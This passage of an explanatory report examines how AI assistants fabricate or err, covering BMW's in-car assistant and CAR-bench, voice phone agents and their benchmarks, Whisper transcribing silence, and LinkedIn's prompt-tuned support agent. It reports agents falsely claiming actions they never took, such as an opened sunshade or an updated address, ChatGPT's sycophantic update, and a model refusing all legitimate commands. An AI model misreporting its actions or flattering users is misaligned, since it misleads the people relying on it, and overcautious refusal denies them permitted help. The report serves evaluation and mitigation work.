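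The extraction score wouldn't catch this error either. The correct sentence has 87 characters, and changing "standby" to "idle" takes six edits, so under plain edit distance the false sentence scores 1 − 6/87 ≈ 0.93 against the true one. The faithful 60-character extract in the earlier example scored only 0.3. A list of BMW's terms, with a check that an answer uses the same ones as its source, would probably catch the error with little extra work.

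### Asking the car to do something

Drivers also want an assistant to open the sunroof or change the route, so it can also make false statements about what it has done. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), from BMW's research division and Augsburg University, tests for this. The model being tested can use 58 tools, which are functions such as reading the weather or setting the fan speed, and must follow 19 policies. A second language model plays the driver.

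The first version had 240 tasks. In 100 of them, the model has everything it needs. In another 50, the request is ambiguous, and the model has to look up the driver's preferences or ask the driver. The other 90 are impossible because the researchers removed a tool, one of a tool's settings or some of the data a tool returns. The model passes these only if it says it can't do what the driver asked.

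In one example, a driver wanted the sunroof half open. A policy required the sunshade to be fully open first, but the researchers had removed the tool that moves it. The model opened the sunroof anyway and told the driver that the sunshade was now fully open. It had invented a fact about the state of the car, which no search of the manual could have prevented.

The researchers ran each task three times and reported two scores. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the model completes at least once, and Pass^3 is the share that it completes all three times. On the impossible tasks, GPT-5 had a Pass@3 of 82% and a Pass^3 of 60%. It failed 18% of the tasks every time and was inconsistent on another 22%, so a driver who repeated a request could get an invented answer after an honest one. On the ambiguous tasks, its Pass@3 was 68% and its Pass^3 was 36%.

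On the benchmark's website, Kirmayr and colleagues list later results for 254 tasks. The best model, GPT-5, had a Pass^3 of 60%, which means it failed 40% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. In a single attempt, it failed 26%. The website therefore overstates the problem when it says the best model hallucinates 40% of the time.

The models also failed in different ways. About 40% of the GPT-4.1 failures that the researchers analysed on the impossible tasks were false claims to have done something it couldn't do. GPT-5 made fewer such claims, and about 70% of its failures were omissions, such as not mentioning that it couldn't make a required weather check. A driver is less likely to notice an omission than a false claim that the sunshade has moved.

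Some of the failures are caused by the test itself, because the model that plays the driver also makes mistakes. Over five attempts at each task, it was the only cause of failure in 8 of the 90 impossible tasks. The models have also improved since then. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *TRACE* that GPT-5.5, without any additions, passed 73.5% of the impossible tasks all three times.

### Putting the rules in code

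The language model in CAR-bench has to remember and apply the policies itself. Kirmayr and colleagues note that a production car would normally have a separate layer of fixed rules to check anything that affects safety. In 2026 several teams added such layers for a competition, which tested their systems on 30 hidden tasks, with three attempts at each.

Matveev (2026), in *Policy as Code*, moved every policy that software can decide from known facts out of the prompt and into the tools. The model writes a short program, and the tools apply the rules when the program calls them. If the high beams may not be on together with the fog lights, the tool that controls them enforces this regardless of what the model writes. If data is missing, the software replaces it with a marker, and any attempt to use the marker stops the program and produces a reply saying the information is unavailable. The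 software also keeps a list of notices that the driver must hear, such as a mention of toll roads, and adds any that the model leaves out. These notices add a little pre-written text to a reply that the model otherwise words freely.

Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, let the model draft its reply and actions, then ran 25 checks in code before anything reached the driver. If the reply is that the windows have been closed, one check looks for the action that closed them. Another allows the model to use an identifier, such as the code for a destination, only if a tool has already returned it. The system also calculates what a policy still requires. For example, under one policy, any window more than 20% open must close when the air conditioning goes on. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the software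 returns the draft with instructions to close the first two.

TRACE used written guidance instead of such checks. A language model wrote the guidance by comparing successful and failed attempts, and the assistant loads it when it is relevant. TRACE won the competition's open track, while Matveev's system won a separate track limited to OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

| System | Language model | Passed all three attempts: baseline | Passed all three attempts: system | Passed at least once: system |
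|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matveev: rules in code | gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 30 (13%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Bouchekir and colleagues: checks on drafts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Wu and colleagues: written guidance | GPT-5.6-Sol | 15 of 30 (50%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The result for rules in code is the most convincing of the three, because 14 extra tasks out of 30 is far more than chance would explain. The runner-up in the gpt-oss track also succeeded in 57 of 90 single attempts, but it passed only 15 tasks all three times, compared with 18 for the system with rules in code. The gain came from consistency, because fixed rules made the system succeed on the same tasks each time. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the same code passed 23 tasks at least once, up from 20, but still passed only 18 all three times.

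The checks on drafts raised the main score by only one task, which could easily be luck. The two systems may also have used different models, because the baseline has the same scores as the one that Wu and colleagues describe as running on GPT-5.6-Sol. On the ten impossible tasks, the checked system succeeded at least once on all ten and every time on seven. It did worse on ambiguous requests, because code can confirm that the driver said yes but not whether the assistant should have asked. The checks also made responses slow for a driver, at 19.2 seconds per turn compared with 3.2 for the baseline.

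TRACE's guidance raised the score by six tasks, which is promising but uncertain with only 30 tasks. TRACE also reports 94.5% on the public tasks, but the guidance was developed on those tasks, so the 70% on hidden tasks is the better estimate of how it would do on new requests.

A separate test supports keeping the final decision outside the model. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 202 voice commands, each with details of the speaker, what the car was doing and the available tools. The model had to choose whether to carry out the command, refuse, ask a question or respond in one of four other ways. The three strongest models wrongly carried out two or three of the 161 commands that called for some other response. A small Llama model given a prompt with general safety advice wrongly carried out none, but only by also refusing all 41 commands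 that it should have carried out. The researchers conclude that a car needs an independent check on permissions and the state of the vehicle before any command takes effect.

Such a check works because software can read whether a window is open. The truth of a sentence about the welcome window is harder for software to check, so the methods that helped on CAR-bench would help less with the questions CarExpert answers.

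### What BMW ships

BMW now offers an AI Assistant on its website and in the My BMW app. In *BMW's New AI Assistant Should Help US Buyers Pick A Car*, Boeriu (2026) writes that it can compare models, find financing offers and answer owners' questions, and expects it to reach the United States by the end of 2026. In the car, BMW uses technology from Amazon. *BMW iX3 40, 637 km di autonomia e Alexa+ a bordo* (Dosi, 2026) reports that the electric iX3 40 comes with Alexa+, the version of Amazon's assistant built on language models.

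The research doesn't show that either product uses CarExpert's two answers or moderator. So neither the failures described here nor the 92% agreement between GPT-4 and BMW's experts is evidence about the assistants BMW's customers use today.

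## Phone agents: errors that speech adds

On a phone call, speech services like those used with CarExpert matter as much as the language model. A phone agent can work out the right refund and still say the wrong amount, and the caller has no screen to check it on.

### Two designs

Phone agents generally follow one of two designs. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. In a speech-to-speech system, a single model takes in sound and produces sound. Both kinds can call tools, for example to look up a booking or issue a refund. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *VAmoS Bench* that the parts of a cascade are often easier to control or replace, while a single model can reply faster and use information in the voice that a transcript loses.

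Suppose a caller gives an airline the booking code BX7D9K and asks for a refund, and the rules allow $50. In a cascade, the recogniser may write P for B, so the lookup fails or finds someone else's booking. While the caller looks for a card, the recogniser may turn background noise into words that look like a "yes", and the language model may take them as consent. The language model may also write that it has refunded the money when it never called the refund tool, or mention a fee that isn't in any policy. Even if it writes "$50" correctly, the synthesiser may say "fifteen dollars".

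A speech-to-speech model can make the same false statements, but they are harder to trace. It may leave no text showing how it interpreted the caller or what it was going to say. Its tool calls are still text, so the operator can see whether it looked up the code with a B or a P. But if it wrongly says "fifteen dollars", nobody can tell from the recording whether it chose the wrong number or mispronounced the right one. The operator can only compare the audio with the amount the refund tool returned.

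### Misheard codes

Codes are hard to recognise because every character has to be right. If a recogniser gets each character right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a six-character code right only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time. A wrong code barely changes the usual measure of speech recognition, the share of words transcribed wrongly.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored recognisers separately on names, dates, codes and similar details. ElevenLabs' Scribe was close to perfect, and the others got 59% to 78% of these details right. Across the study's seven cascades, those with better scores tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 0.93). The language model matters too. Of two cascades with the same recogniser, the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of its tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

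Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) found in *τ-Voice* that phone agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter. The agent then couldn't confirm the caller's identity, which blocked the remaining steps.

An operator can also make the identity check more forgiving. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the VAmoS team, the check accepted some names that sounded like the one on file. Roughly three in ten of the successful calls depended on this. The method requires the first letter to match, so it could still reject "Kamila" for "Camila". A looser check makes it easier to impersonate a customer, although callers in this test also had to give an account number and another personal detail.

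### Words recognised in silence

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. One version, large-v3, gets about 4.6 million downloads a month. In September 2026, Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reported a test of three OpenAI versions on 4,421 audio clips in which a voice detector had found no speech. All three produced words on every clip. (Another table in the paper gives 99.9% for large-v3.)

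Zolkepli collected these clips by looking for ones on which a model failed, so that figure is not a general error rate. On clips chosen in other ways, large-v3 produced words for 26 of 42 recordings of silence (62%), 90% of 1,168 recordings of other sounds and 97% of 600 music clips. Some of the music clips may contain singing.

The cause resembles the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe in text models. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio contains no speech, the model writes phrases that were common in its training, such as "thank you for watching". More than half of large-v3's outputs on the 4,421 clips exactly matched an entry in a list of known invented phrases. An operator could block those phrases, but only when it already knows that nobody was speaking, because callers also say "thank you".

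Training a recogniser to stay silent when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper, whose training included audio without speech, produced words on only 8.5% of the 4,421 clips. But it recovered just 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. On the phone, this would feel like a false refusal, because the caller answers a question and the agent carries on as if they hadn't.

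Zolkepli got a better result by also training large-v3 on synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, which gave the model examples of when to write "thank you for watching" as well as when not to. The best version produced words on only 1 of the 42 silent recordings and on 48% of the 4,421 clips, and it recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. However, its accuracy in other languages got worse, and the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.31 to 0.40.

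None of this audio was telephone quality. Many phone agents also run a voice detector before the recogniser, which should filter out most silence. A detector is less useful when the background noise is speech. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, phone agents completed 39% of calls with no background noise, 41% with street noise and 27% with café chatter, but only 9% with a television on. In the logs, agents treated the broadcast as the caller's words and answered it.

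### Checks while the caller waits

A wait as long as GOV.UK Chat's ten seconds could easily make a phone caller think the line had gone dead. People in conversation typically reply after about a fifth of a second. EVA-Bench allows much longer gaps, because no system it tested could reply that fast. An ordinary reply gets full marks for timing if it starts after half a second to two seconds, and none if it takes 3.5 seconds or more. If the agent has to use a tool, the two-second limit rises to three seconds and the 3.5-second limit to five. The simplest GPT-4 judge that BMW tested took 4.5 seconds per answer, so that check alone would leave an ordinary reply with no marks for timing.

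Accuracy and speed conflict even without such a check. The three most accurate cascades in EVA-Bench took more than five seconds on average when they used a tool. The two cascades that scored best on the caller's experience took less than 2.7 seconds but were less accurate. The study left out some techniques that operators use to save time, so a production system could be faster.

One of those techniques is to start reading the first sentence aloud while the language model is writing the next. A check on the full answer then comes too late to stop a mistake in that sentence. A website can hold back a sentence or correct it on the screen, but a phone agent can only add another, such as "Sorry, I should have said fifty dollars." By then the caller may have written down the wrong amount or hung up. Checking a speech-to-speech model is harder still, because another program may have to transcribe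 its audio before a text check can start.

Checking facts before the agent puts them into a sentence would be quicker. Software could stop the agent from announcing a refund until the refund tool reports success, and then insert the amount from the tool's result. This is the same idea as the rules in code that helped on CAR-bench. The agent can also read a code back to the caller, which takes an extra turn but catches mishearing, and it can send the final amount by text message. A phrase such as "let me check that" gives the agent a few more seconds, but in *VAmoS Part Deux*, such phrases on one platform caused the simulated caller to hang up, even though it had been told to wait.

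### Four tests with simulated callers

τ-Voice, EVA-Bench and the two VAmoS studies tested complete phone agents. In each test, an AI system played the caller, and the agent could look up and change records with tools.

| Test | Design | Tasks completed | Figure for false statements alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues: τ-Voice, March 2026 | 278 tasks, 3 voice systems | 31–51% in clean audio, 26–38% in realistic audio | 12 of 91 examined failures |
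| Bogavelli and colleagues: EVA-Bench, May 2026 | 213 scenarios, 12 systems, 5 attempts each | 34–74% | Only for replies spoken wrongly |
| Meyer and colleagues: VAmoS Bench, July 2026 | 100 scenarios, 11 systems, 3 attempts each | 43–71% | At least 27 of 1,290 failed checks |
| Meyer and colleagues: VAmoS Part Deux, September 2026 | 100 tasks, 14 systems, 3 attempts each | 17–45% | None |

τ-Voice is the only one of the four that compares speech with text on the same tasks, which come from shops, airlines and telecom companies. In text, GPT-5 completed 85%. The best voice system, from xAI, completed 51% when callers had American accents and there was no background noise. With varied accents, noise, gaps in the audio and interruptions, it completed 38%.

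Much of the drop from 85% to 51% probably comes from using a model that can reply quickly, not from speech itself. GPT-5 can reason for a long time before it replies, while a voice system has to answer within a second or two. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, completed 54% of the tasks in text, only three points more than the best voice system. The further drop to 38% is better evidence of the harm from poor audio and interruptions. On shopping tasks, accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 18 points and Google's by only one, although the accents came from synthetic voices. All three voice systems date from December 2025 to February 2026, so newer ones may do better.

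EVA-Bench covers airline bookings, staff requests in health care and IT support. A call passes on accuracy only if the agent makes exactly the right changes to the records, commits no serious breach of faithfulness (such as misreporting what a tool returned), and speaks at least 95% of its graded turns correctly. A call passes on experience if the agent's timing is good, its replies are short enough to follow and the conversation makes progress. No system passed more than half of its calls on both. These three show how the scores can diverge:

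| System | Tasks completed | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Turns spoken correctly | Passed on accuracy | Passed on experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (speech-to-speech) | 73.9% | 0.36 | 99.6% | 46.7% | 57% |
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 (cascade) | 60.9% | 0.75 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 0.7% |
| Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B and Voxtral (cascade) | 41.7% | 0.55 | 91.3% | 20.5% | 27.3% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed the most tasks of the three but scored lowest on faithfulness. The cascade with GPT-5.4 was the most faithful, but so slow that almost every call failed on experience.

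Another of the cascades spoke 97.7% of its turns correctly. At that rate, about one ten-turn call in five would contain a misspoken turn, if errors are independent. The mistakes were mostly in codes and similar strings of letters and digits, which callers can't correct from context. The scores for the two designs aren't strictly comparable, because the judge compares a cascade's audio with the written reply but can check a speech-to-speech model's audio only for details that came from the caller or a tool.

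Consistency was also poor. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 71% of the scenarios on accuracy at least once in five attempts, but its estimated chance of passing all five (Pass^5) was 28%.

Neither cascades nor speech-to-speech systems are clearly better. When the caller had a French accent, cascades' task completion rate fell by 10 points on average, while no speech-to-speech model became significantly less accurate. But the study used only one French-accented voice. The two VAmoS studies had different results. In July, on calls about a fictional bank's credit cards, the best cascade completed 71% and the best speech-to-speech system 67%. In September, speech-to-speech systems took the top four places. But six of the systems they beat used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the result may reflect the choice of language model more than the design. Those six scored between 17% and 36%,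 so the rest of the system also makes a large difference.

The September calls were about electricity bills. Each caller made two to four requests, and some were angry. Completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 44.7%, compared with 43.0% to 71.0% in July, but the subject and the systems had also changed. In September, agents completed 56% of calls with two requests, 35% with three and 24% with four. Once the next request came up, some agents dropped an action that the caller had already confirmed. Others left out a figure or stated the wrong policy limit. These limits covered matters such as how many months a customer could take to pay off a debt, so stating a wrong one is the same kind of error as Cursor's invented login rule.

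### How many of the failures were fabrications

An agent can fail a task without saying anything false. In the July study, the bank's rules required the agent to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without a freeze, only 1 of 33 calls passed. In the other 32, the agent could have broken the rule without saying anything untrue. An agent can also invent a fee while completing a task correctly.

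Ray and colleagues come closest to separating fabrication from other errors. Two people examined 91 failed calls and identified the first critical error in each. They labelled 12 as hallucinations, 26 as transcription errors and 29 as errors of logic. Most of the rest were mistakes by the simulated caller. In one hallucination, the agent said, "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. The sample included only failed calls on selected tasks, so it doesn't show how often a caller would hear a fabrication. The count of 12 also leaves out any false statement that followed an earlier error, such as a misheard name.

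In the July VAmoS study, Meyer and colleagues reviewed the judge's explanations for 1,290 failed checks and found at least 27 false claims about actions or accounts. No tool result supported 14 of these claims. One agent said it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered another, but it had only placed an order. Twenty-seven is small next to the 3,243 calls that received a verdict, but it is a minimum because the checks differed from call to call and could miss a false claim that fell outside them.

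EVA-Bench's faithfulness score is broader. The judge found a serious fault in 43.5% of conversations, but it counted five kinds: invented values in a tool call, misreported tool results, broken policies, failure to clarify an ambiguous request, and other unsupported statements. An agent that skips a required confirmation can therefore get the same low score as one that makes up a fee. The separate score for spoken turns isolates one source of false statements, the synthesiser misreading a correct reply.

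Every system in the September study failed three tasks that show how a phone agent can be wrong without making anything up. In these tasks, the customer had paid the latest bill but missed an instalment on an older debt. The main account tool reported only unpaid bills, so it returned zero, and agents repeated that figure to the caller even though another tool had the right answer. A groundedness check would pass the zero because it came from the operator's data.

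Callers often can't tell that something has gone wrong. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" doesn't know whether it was. In the same study, the simulated caller judged 2,072 calls successful when they ended, but 1,122 of them (54%) had failed. Some failed because of an omission, so this figure isn't a count of false statements either, but it is a good reason not to measure accuracy with a survey at the end of the call.

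### Using language models to grade calls

Graders of phone calls have to follow long conversations full of transcription errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, August 2026) compared two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with three trained people on 242 conversations about shopping and telecom problems. The LLM judges' ratings were close to the people's on how efficiently the agent used its turns and whether it asked for confirmation when needed.

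The judges and the three people scored safety in the telecom calls very differently. On two safety scores, including one for actions that can't be undone, the people averaged about 0.9, while both judges gave about 0.2. Singh and colleagues think the gap comes mainly from calls that the agent should hand to a person, such as those about a locked SIM card. The judges sometimes treated the handover as a failure to finish the job. The judges were more lenient on whether the agent achieved the caller's goal despite recognition errors, giving telecom calls about 0.3, while the three people averaged about 0.1.

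The exact figures need caution because some of the human scores for "recall", which should be at most 1, are as high as 1.13. The human raters also disagreed. In one set of telecom calls, their average counts of the turns an agent took to recover from an error were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. None of the scores measures fabrication separately.

LLM judges seem more reliable when the question is narrow. In the September VAmoS study, Meyer and colleagues first gave a judge general written criteria, and it agreed with a conventional program on 76 of 88 calls. Agreement rose to 85 when they supplied the relevant part of the call and asked about specific facts, such as whether the agent had stated a particular amount before the customer agreed to pay it. The program made mistakes too, so agreement with it isn't the same as accuracy. An operator could easily write its own checks using similarly specific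 questions.

A judge that reads only text can't detect a refund of "fifty" that the synthesiser pronounced as "fifteen". EVA-Bench uses a judge that listens to the recording. Linguists who heard the same audio without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other (0.78 compared with 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The benchmark's faithfulness judge scored higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.74 between the linguists, but they had seen the verdicts of candidate judges before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement.

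## LinkedIn's support agent: error rates before and after prompt tuning

Unlike the four phone tests, a study from LinkedIn compares a support agent's fabrication rate before and after a change to the agent, which in this case is text-based. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system rewrites its own prompt, tests the new versions and releases the best one. In a small offline test, 5.3% of replies contained an unsupported claim with plain retrieval, compared with under 0.1% with the full system.

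LinkedIn provides support in more than 36 languages, and its products and help pages change constantly. Its support agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The company decided against retraining the model because retraining would not keep up, and instead changed the prompts, documents and checks around it.

### Letting the agent decide when to search

LinkedIn's agent uses retrieval as a tool, so the model decides whether to search and how to word the query. If a member asks "Why was I charged twice?", it can search for duplicate charges and then, if that doesn't help, for subscription renewals.

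The knowledge base combines help articles, learning material and product documentation. Software labels each document with its product, language and snapshot date. A snapshot is a copy of the knowledge base at one moment. Each refresh creates a new snapshot, and a pointer limits the search to the latest one, so retired pages no longer appear in results. LinkedIn keeps the older snapshots so its staff can check which documents the agent could search on the day it gave a wrong answer. The model and the snapshot stay fixed during each round of prompt tuning, so a change in the documents can't be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

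This design risks the model answering without looking anything up. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave GPT-5-mini one tool that returned short snippets and another that opened the full passage. In three tests of 1,000 questions each, the model at its lowest reasoning setting answered 215, 261 and 617 questions without opening any passage. When the software rejected such answers and told the model to read first, accuracy on those questions rose by 15 to 20 points.

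Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, had a similar problem. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that GPT-5 didn't call the tools that supply a customer's details until they added an explicit instruction. The older GPT-4.1 had called them based on context alone.

Letting the model control the search isn't clearly better than using a fixed pipeline. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) found that the agent worded its queries slightly better, but a fixed pipeline with a reranker was better at putting the right documents first. On a fact-checking task, the agent's recall was only 49%, which suggests that it skipped the search for about half of the requests that needed one. The paper's text describes the opposite error, searching too often, but that wouldn't lower recall. Wang and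 colleagues don't report how often LinkedIn's agent answered without searching.

### How the prompt search works

Revising the prompt by hand for one part of LinkedIn's business could take weeks. The company replaced this work with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection:

1. A language model writes N different prompts from LinkedIn's business rules.
2. The software runs each prompt on a set of test cases and scores the results. It stores the scores so that it doesn't have to test the same prompt twice.
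3. It keeps the K prompts with the highest scores.
4. It picks two of these at random, blends them into a new prompt (crossover) and alters the result (mutation). It repeats this until there are N prompts again.
5. It goes back to step 2 for a set number of rounds and then returns the best prompt.

Suppose N is 10 and K is 3. One surviving prompt includes "Search before answering any question about billing." Another includes "If two articles conflict, ask which product the member uses." The blend contains both, and a mutation might extend the first to questions about account access. Testing the seven new prompts in the next round takes 700 runs if there are 100 test cases.

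The software discards any prompt that breaks a business rule, or scores it as zero, however well the prompt does otherwise. Without this filter, the search might select a prompt that leaves out a notice members are supposed to receive, because the agent completes more cancellations without it. The filter checks only prompts, so the agent's replies can still break the same rules.

LinkedIn's published test of the search used only 30 examples. In each one, the agent had to choose between searching the knowledge base and passing the user to a person. After two rounds, the average prompt's accuracy had risen from 62.6% to 68.0%, and the best prompt's from 66.7% to 73.3%, or from 20 correct choices to 22. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search needs both crossover and mutation, because the best prompt didn't improve when they removed either, but that conclusion also rests on a difference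 of two examples. The test measured only routing, so it provides no evidence about whether tuning reduced invented answers.

It also doesn't show how the winning prompt would do on new cases. When software tries many prompts on a few examples, one may win by luck. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tuned prompts for five benchmarks and found an average gain of 7.9 points on the examples used to choose the prompt, but only 5.2 points on new ones. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen on 24 tasks raised the score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24.

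Tuning can also make a prompt less accurate. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) gave one popular optimiser 30 arithmetic problems to learn from, with GPT-4o-mini answering. Accuracy on new problems fell from 62.4% with the original prompt to 34.0% with the tuned one, while a fixed prompt written for the task reached 70.0%. An operator should therefore keep a separate set of questions that are not used in tuning, and the set has to be large enough to reveal differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for a groundedness judge tied on 24 examples but differed by eight points on 120 new ones.

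### Regression checks, staged release and rollback

LinkedIn usually runs the tuning loop once a week. It can also start a round when the knowledge base changes or when monitoring shows that the agent is performing worse. A round takes hours to days. The new prompt then has to pass a regression check, which tests whether anything that worked before has stopped working.

An average score can hide such damage. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's tests, on legal questions, the tuned prompt corrected eight answers but made nine correct ones wrong. Accuracy fell by only two points, although 17 of the 49 answers had changed between right and wrong. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) proposes comparing versions case by case and treating a newly broken case as the most serious warning. Under its rule, a new version replaces the old one only if it fixes enough cases and breaks few. LinkedIn doesn't publish its pass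 mark or how many answers its new prompts broke.

A prompt that passes goes to a small share of users first. LinkedIn doesn't give its percentages, but Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5% to 10% for one or two days, and returning to the old prompt immediately if results get worse. LinkedIn tries bigger changes, such as new ways of running the agent, in new, low-traffic workflows before extending them to busy ones.

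LinkedIn can easily roll back prompts because it stores them as numbered versions, separate from the program's code. Faulty documents are harder to deal with. When bad data got into the search index, rebuilding the index would have taken hours, so LinkedIn redirected searches to content it knew to be safe, which cut the recovery time to minutes.

A rare fabrication can easily go unseen in a small release. LinkedIn's later live test covered about 88,700 conversations about product and technical questions in two weeks, so a release to 1% of that traffic would cover roughly 440 conversations a week. If a new prompt caused an invented rule in one conversation out of 500, there would be a 41% chance (0.998⁴⁴⁰) that no user would see one in the first week. If one did appear, somebody would still have to recognise it as false.

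OpenAI had this second problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline tests looked good and that users in a small live test liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update. A staged release protects users only from faults that the operator measures, and none of OpenAI's tests measured flattery. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

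### The offline test on 100 interactions

Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the agent on 100 past support interactions, running each interaction several times. GPT-4.1 marked a reply as a hallucination if any factual claim in it had no support in the retrieved articles, and as complete if it addressed every part of the question.

| Version | Replies with an unsupported claim | Complete replies | Overall score (0 to 3) |
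|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 5.3% | 78.7% | 2.59 |
| Simple agent, ReAct style | 4.8% | 79.0% | 2.56 |
| Simple agent, OpenAI tools | 6.2% | 75.0% | 2.48 |
| Full system | under 0.1% | 87.8% | 2.78 |

ReAct is a common pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The two simple agents could decide when to search but lacked the rest of LinkedIn's system. They did about as well as plain retrieval, so letting the model control the search doesn't explain the improvement.

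The figure of under 0.1% is much less certain than it looks, because repeated runs of the same interaction aren't independent cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that treating related test items as independent can produce a margin of error less than a third of its true size. For repeated runs, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) advises calculating the margin from the number of problems and using any remaining budget for new problems.

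LinkedIn's test has at most 100 independent cases. Even if the full system made no unsupported claims in them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate of such claims at about 3%, 30 times the reported figure.

The improvement over plain retrieval is probably real, but the test doesn't quite prove it. At worst, the 5.3% came from about five interactions that plain retrieval got wrong every time. If the two versions were equally reliable, a five-to-none difference in either direction would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence would be stronger if the failures were spread over many interactions, but the paper doesn't say whether they were. The rise in completeness is also uncertain because a gain of nine points on 100 interactions has a margin of error of roughly ten points. Comparing the same interactions in both versions could narrow that margin.

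The test also doesn't isolate the effect of prompt tuning. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to explicit constraints that tell the agent to build its answer from the retrieved articles and not from what it learned in training. An engineer could have written such an instruction by hand. To measure the effect of tuning, LinkedIn would have to compare a tuned prompt with a good handwritten one in the same full system. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at another company in which automatic prompt tuning alone reduced the share of a support agent's answers flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules only modestly, from 68.6% to 58.6%.

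DoorDash, the food delivery company, reports a similar improvement in its support for couriers. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail with two stages. A lightweight program first measures how similar the reply is to passages in the help article. Only replies that score too low go to a language model, which checks whether the article supports them. DoorDash credits the guardrail with cutting hallucinations by 90% but doesn't give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. The first stage may also pass a reply that changes one important word, as BMW's assistant did when it confused the "idle" and "standby" states.

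*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a further 90% cut in the error rate of DoorDash's support chatbot in simulated conversations, this time after the team replaced the raw logs in the model's input with a short structured summary of the case. The company says the result carried over to real conversations, but again gives no rates. LinkedIn's figures are more useful because they include a starting rate and a sample size, so readers can see how uncertain they are.

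### Separate scores make the judge more reliable

LinkedIn's prompt search uses scores from the same kind of judge that graded the offline test, so a prompt could be chosen partly because GPT-4.1 overrates the answers that prompt produces. To check the judge, three trained reviewers labelled 100 support chats without knowing which version of the agent had written the replies. The judge agreed with the reviewers 87% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time.

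Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the evaluation to see which ones mattered:

| Scores the judge gave | Agreement with the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Groundedness, relevance and completeness | 87% |
| Without completeness | 86% |
| Without relevance | 82% |
| Without groundedness | 76% |
| One overall score only | 67% |

A single score makes the judge weigh faults against strengths. Suppose a reply politely answers every part of a question but invents a £5 fee. A judge might reasonably give it 2.5 out of 3, which would hide the invented fee. The reply would fail a separate groundedness check. Removing the completeness score caused a one-point loss, which is a single chat and could be chance, but the 20-point drop from using only an overall score is too large to dismiss. LinkedIn found a similar effect when it graded translations of 300 chats between English and Chinese. Accuracy was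 76.5% with one judge and 84.8% with a set of judges that had separate tasks.

Scoring groundedness and correctness separately also shows where a judge is too generous. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 as a judge with human raters on answers from a student policy assistant. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average groundedness score was 1.67 and the raters' was 1.63. For correctness, the judge averaged 1.44 and the raters 1.24. Combining the two scores into one average would have shown a gap of about 0.12, compared with 0.20 for correctness alone.

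Operators can tune a judge's prompt just as they tune an agent's. At Nubank, three analysts labelled support conversations, and an optimiser rewrote the judges' instructions so that their verdicts would match the labels. On conversations not used for tuning, one judge's accuracy rose from 58% to 73% and another's from 69% to 89%. Before tuning, the second judge was less accurate than always giving the most common verdict, which would have been right 78% of the time.

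LinkedIn's judge agreed with the reviewers on 87% of chats. That is enough to show which of two versions is clearly better, but a 13% disagreement rate is too high to confirm a fabrication rate below 0.1%. The paper doesn't report how many of the disagreements were fabrications that the judge missed.

### The live test

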